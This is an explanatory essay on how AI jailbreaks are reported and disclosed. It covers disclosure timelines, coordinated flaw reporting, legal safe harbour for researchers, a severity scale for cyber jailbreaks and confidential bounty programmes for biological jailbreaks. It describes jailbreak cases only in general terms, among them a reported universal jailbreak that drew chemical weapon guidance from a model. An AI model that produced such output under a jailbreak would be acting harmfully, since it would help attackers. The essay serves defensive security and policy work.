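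It is less clear whether a serious jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix counts as a security vulnerability. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example, but its definition requires a feasible fix. A separate exception lets Transluce withhold details if publishing them would do more harm than good, especially when nobody can patch the system, as with a model whose weights are public.

Transluce may also withhold some attacks to test the developer's repair. For example, it might find 50 working attacks, give the developer 30 and keep 20. If the 30 stop working after the repair but 12 of the other 20 still succeed, the developer has blocked the examples it was given without removing the weakness. Few outsiders could run this check, because it requires attacks that the developer has never seen.

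Transluce may publish flaws without warning the developer if the developer has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy that protects them. But Transluce also says that a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from following its policy. The 60-day limit therefore gives the public less assurance about flaws that Transluce finds through privileged access, because the developer can insist on such an agreement.

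### Flaws that affect several companies

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. If the finder tells them all, more people know the method before every company has a fix, and the slowest company may ask the rest to stay silent for longer. Businesses that build products on these models may also need a warning, but a finder can't easily list those businesses because the public often doesn't know which model a product uses.

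*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes a shared system for handling these problems. Its 34 co-authors came from software security, machine learning, law and other fields. A summary of the proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), describes a central office that would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected, including the companies that supply data and host models.

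Each report would follow a standard form. The finder would identify the system, record the time, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and say which of the developer's policies it violates. Tags would help the developer decide what to fix first. For flaws in a model's answers, the finder would also report how often the bad answer appears.

That frequency matters because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a jailbreak works in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%. The developer changes a filter, tries the jailbreak ten times and sees it fail every time. If the filter had done nothing, ten failures in a row would still happen with probability

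0.85^10 ≈ 20%

The developer would need 19 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Without the original rate, it could not know how many attempts a meaningful test would need.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends flaw reports into the CERT Coordination Center's process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI developers can choose whether to take part.

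### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who looks for jailbreaks may break a developer's terms of use just by asking for forbidden material. Many developers' terms also prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which a careful test may require. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Some researchers therefore do not report the flaws they find, so developers do not know to fix them.

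Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. The developer would publish rules for testing and take legal action only if it had evidence that a researcher had broken them. It would also let people report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while it worked on a fix. The rules could still forbid researchers from reading other customers' data or disrupting the service.

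In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets support the proposal, citing HackerOne's experience that outsiders catch weaknesses that internal teams miss. HackerOne helped write the proposal and earns money by running reporting programmes, so it would gain if more developers started such programmes. Its argument from experience is still fair, since companies have used these programmes in software security for years.

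### Who decides how serious a flaw is

A developer that receives a report of a flaw usually also rates the flaw's severity. That rating can determine how quickly staff respond and how much the finder is paid, and a low rating makes the developer look better. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several leading developers. In its experience, developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee action.

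The US government and Anthropic judged the alleged Fable 5 jailbreak very differently. The government considered it serious enough to stop access to the model. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it had only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic added that other public models could do the same.

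Anthropic then drafted a public scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic rates each jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily an attacker could find the technique. Graders can raise the calculated level, for example when no near-term fix exists, but they can't lower it.

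A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The disputed Fable 5 jailbreak would probably score zero too, if Anthropic's account of it is correct. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic had just made the same argument in its own defence, which is a good reason for someone else to settle the final version.

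The part of the score that measures how easy a technique is to find gives zero to a jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps confidential and the maximum to one already on social media. This reflects the immediate danger, since more attackers can use a public method. But if developers used the total score to set payments or deadlines, a finder who kept a jailbreak confidential would get less money or a slower fix than one who posted it online.

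Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and ask other developers to help extend it to biology and other dangerous subjects. They also want people who find flaws to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count the decision in published totals.

### Jailbreak programmes that require silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaint concerns the non-disclosure agreements that finders sign to join the programmes for biological jailbreaks.

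| Programme | Who can take part | Top reward | What the finder can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign the agreement | $35,000 | No jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign the agreement | $50,000 | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings, under the GPT-5.5 terms |
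| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic says it pays only for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information according to its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal marking guide. A finder who disagrees with the grade can't publish the jailbreak for others to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) also made all communications confidential. When OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme in July, it doubled the top reward to $50,000 and kept the requirement to sign an agreement.

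The developers have a strong reason for some of this secrecy. Publishing a biological jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help someone build a weapon. Even after the fix, an attacker might adapt the method or use it on another company's model. Anthropic also gives participants its test questions, and publishing those would spoil the test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early disclosure is dangerous, but they think the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

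Their objection is strongest where the confidentiality has no end date. Knowing that a finder defeated a filter in March and the company repaired it in May doesn't help an attacker. The agreements also leave unclear whether a finder may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. For ordinary vulnerabilities in its services, by contrast, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

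Finders who refuse to sign have few good alternatives. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a public form for universal jailbreaks, but only for those that elicit information about biological threats. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI tells people to report model problems by email. Barton-Cooper did so in October 2025, reporting a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

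Despite that reply, someone may have read the report or repaired the model. A company may also have a legal reason for saying little. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this legal risk discourages companies from acknowledging reports, though they have no direct evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence.

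Confidential programmes also limit what the Belfer Center's researchers could see. A developer might pay for 40 jailbreaks in a year and repair every one, but if the finders can't publish and the company says nothing, neither the flaws nor the repairs would appear in the study. The developer would get no public credit for the repairs and would look the same as one that ignored all 40.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and how long each company took to fix them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would go further and give an oversight body the full findings of each assessment, so that the body could hold the company to any corrective action. The Belfer Center's researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields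 such as medicines, transport and finance, and they also favour formal procedures for response and follow-up.

A public entry for one flaw could be very short. It might record that an evaluator reported a jailbreak of a biology filter on 3 March, that the developer rated its severity as high and changed the filter on 20 March, and that 20 attacks the evaluator had held back all failed against the changed filter. By the method used earlier for tests with no successes, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 14%, so the entry would not prove that the filter was secure. It would show readers that the developer had acted and that someone else had checked the change, without revealing to attackers how the jailbreak worked.
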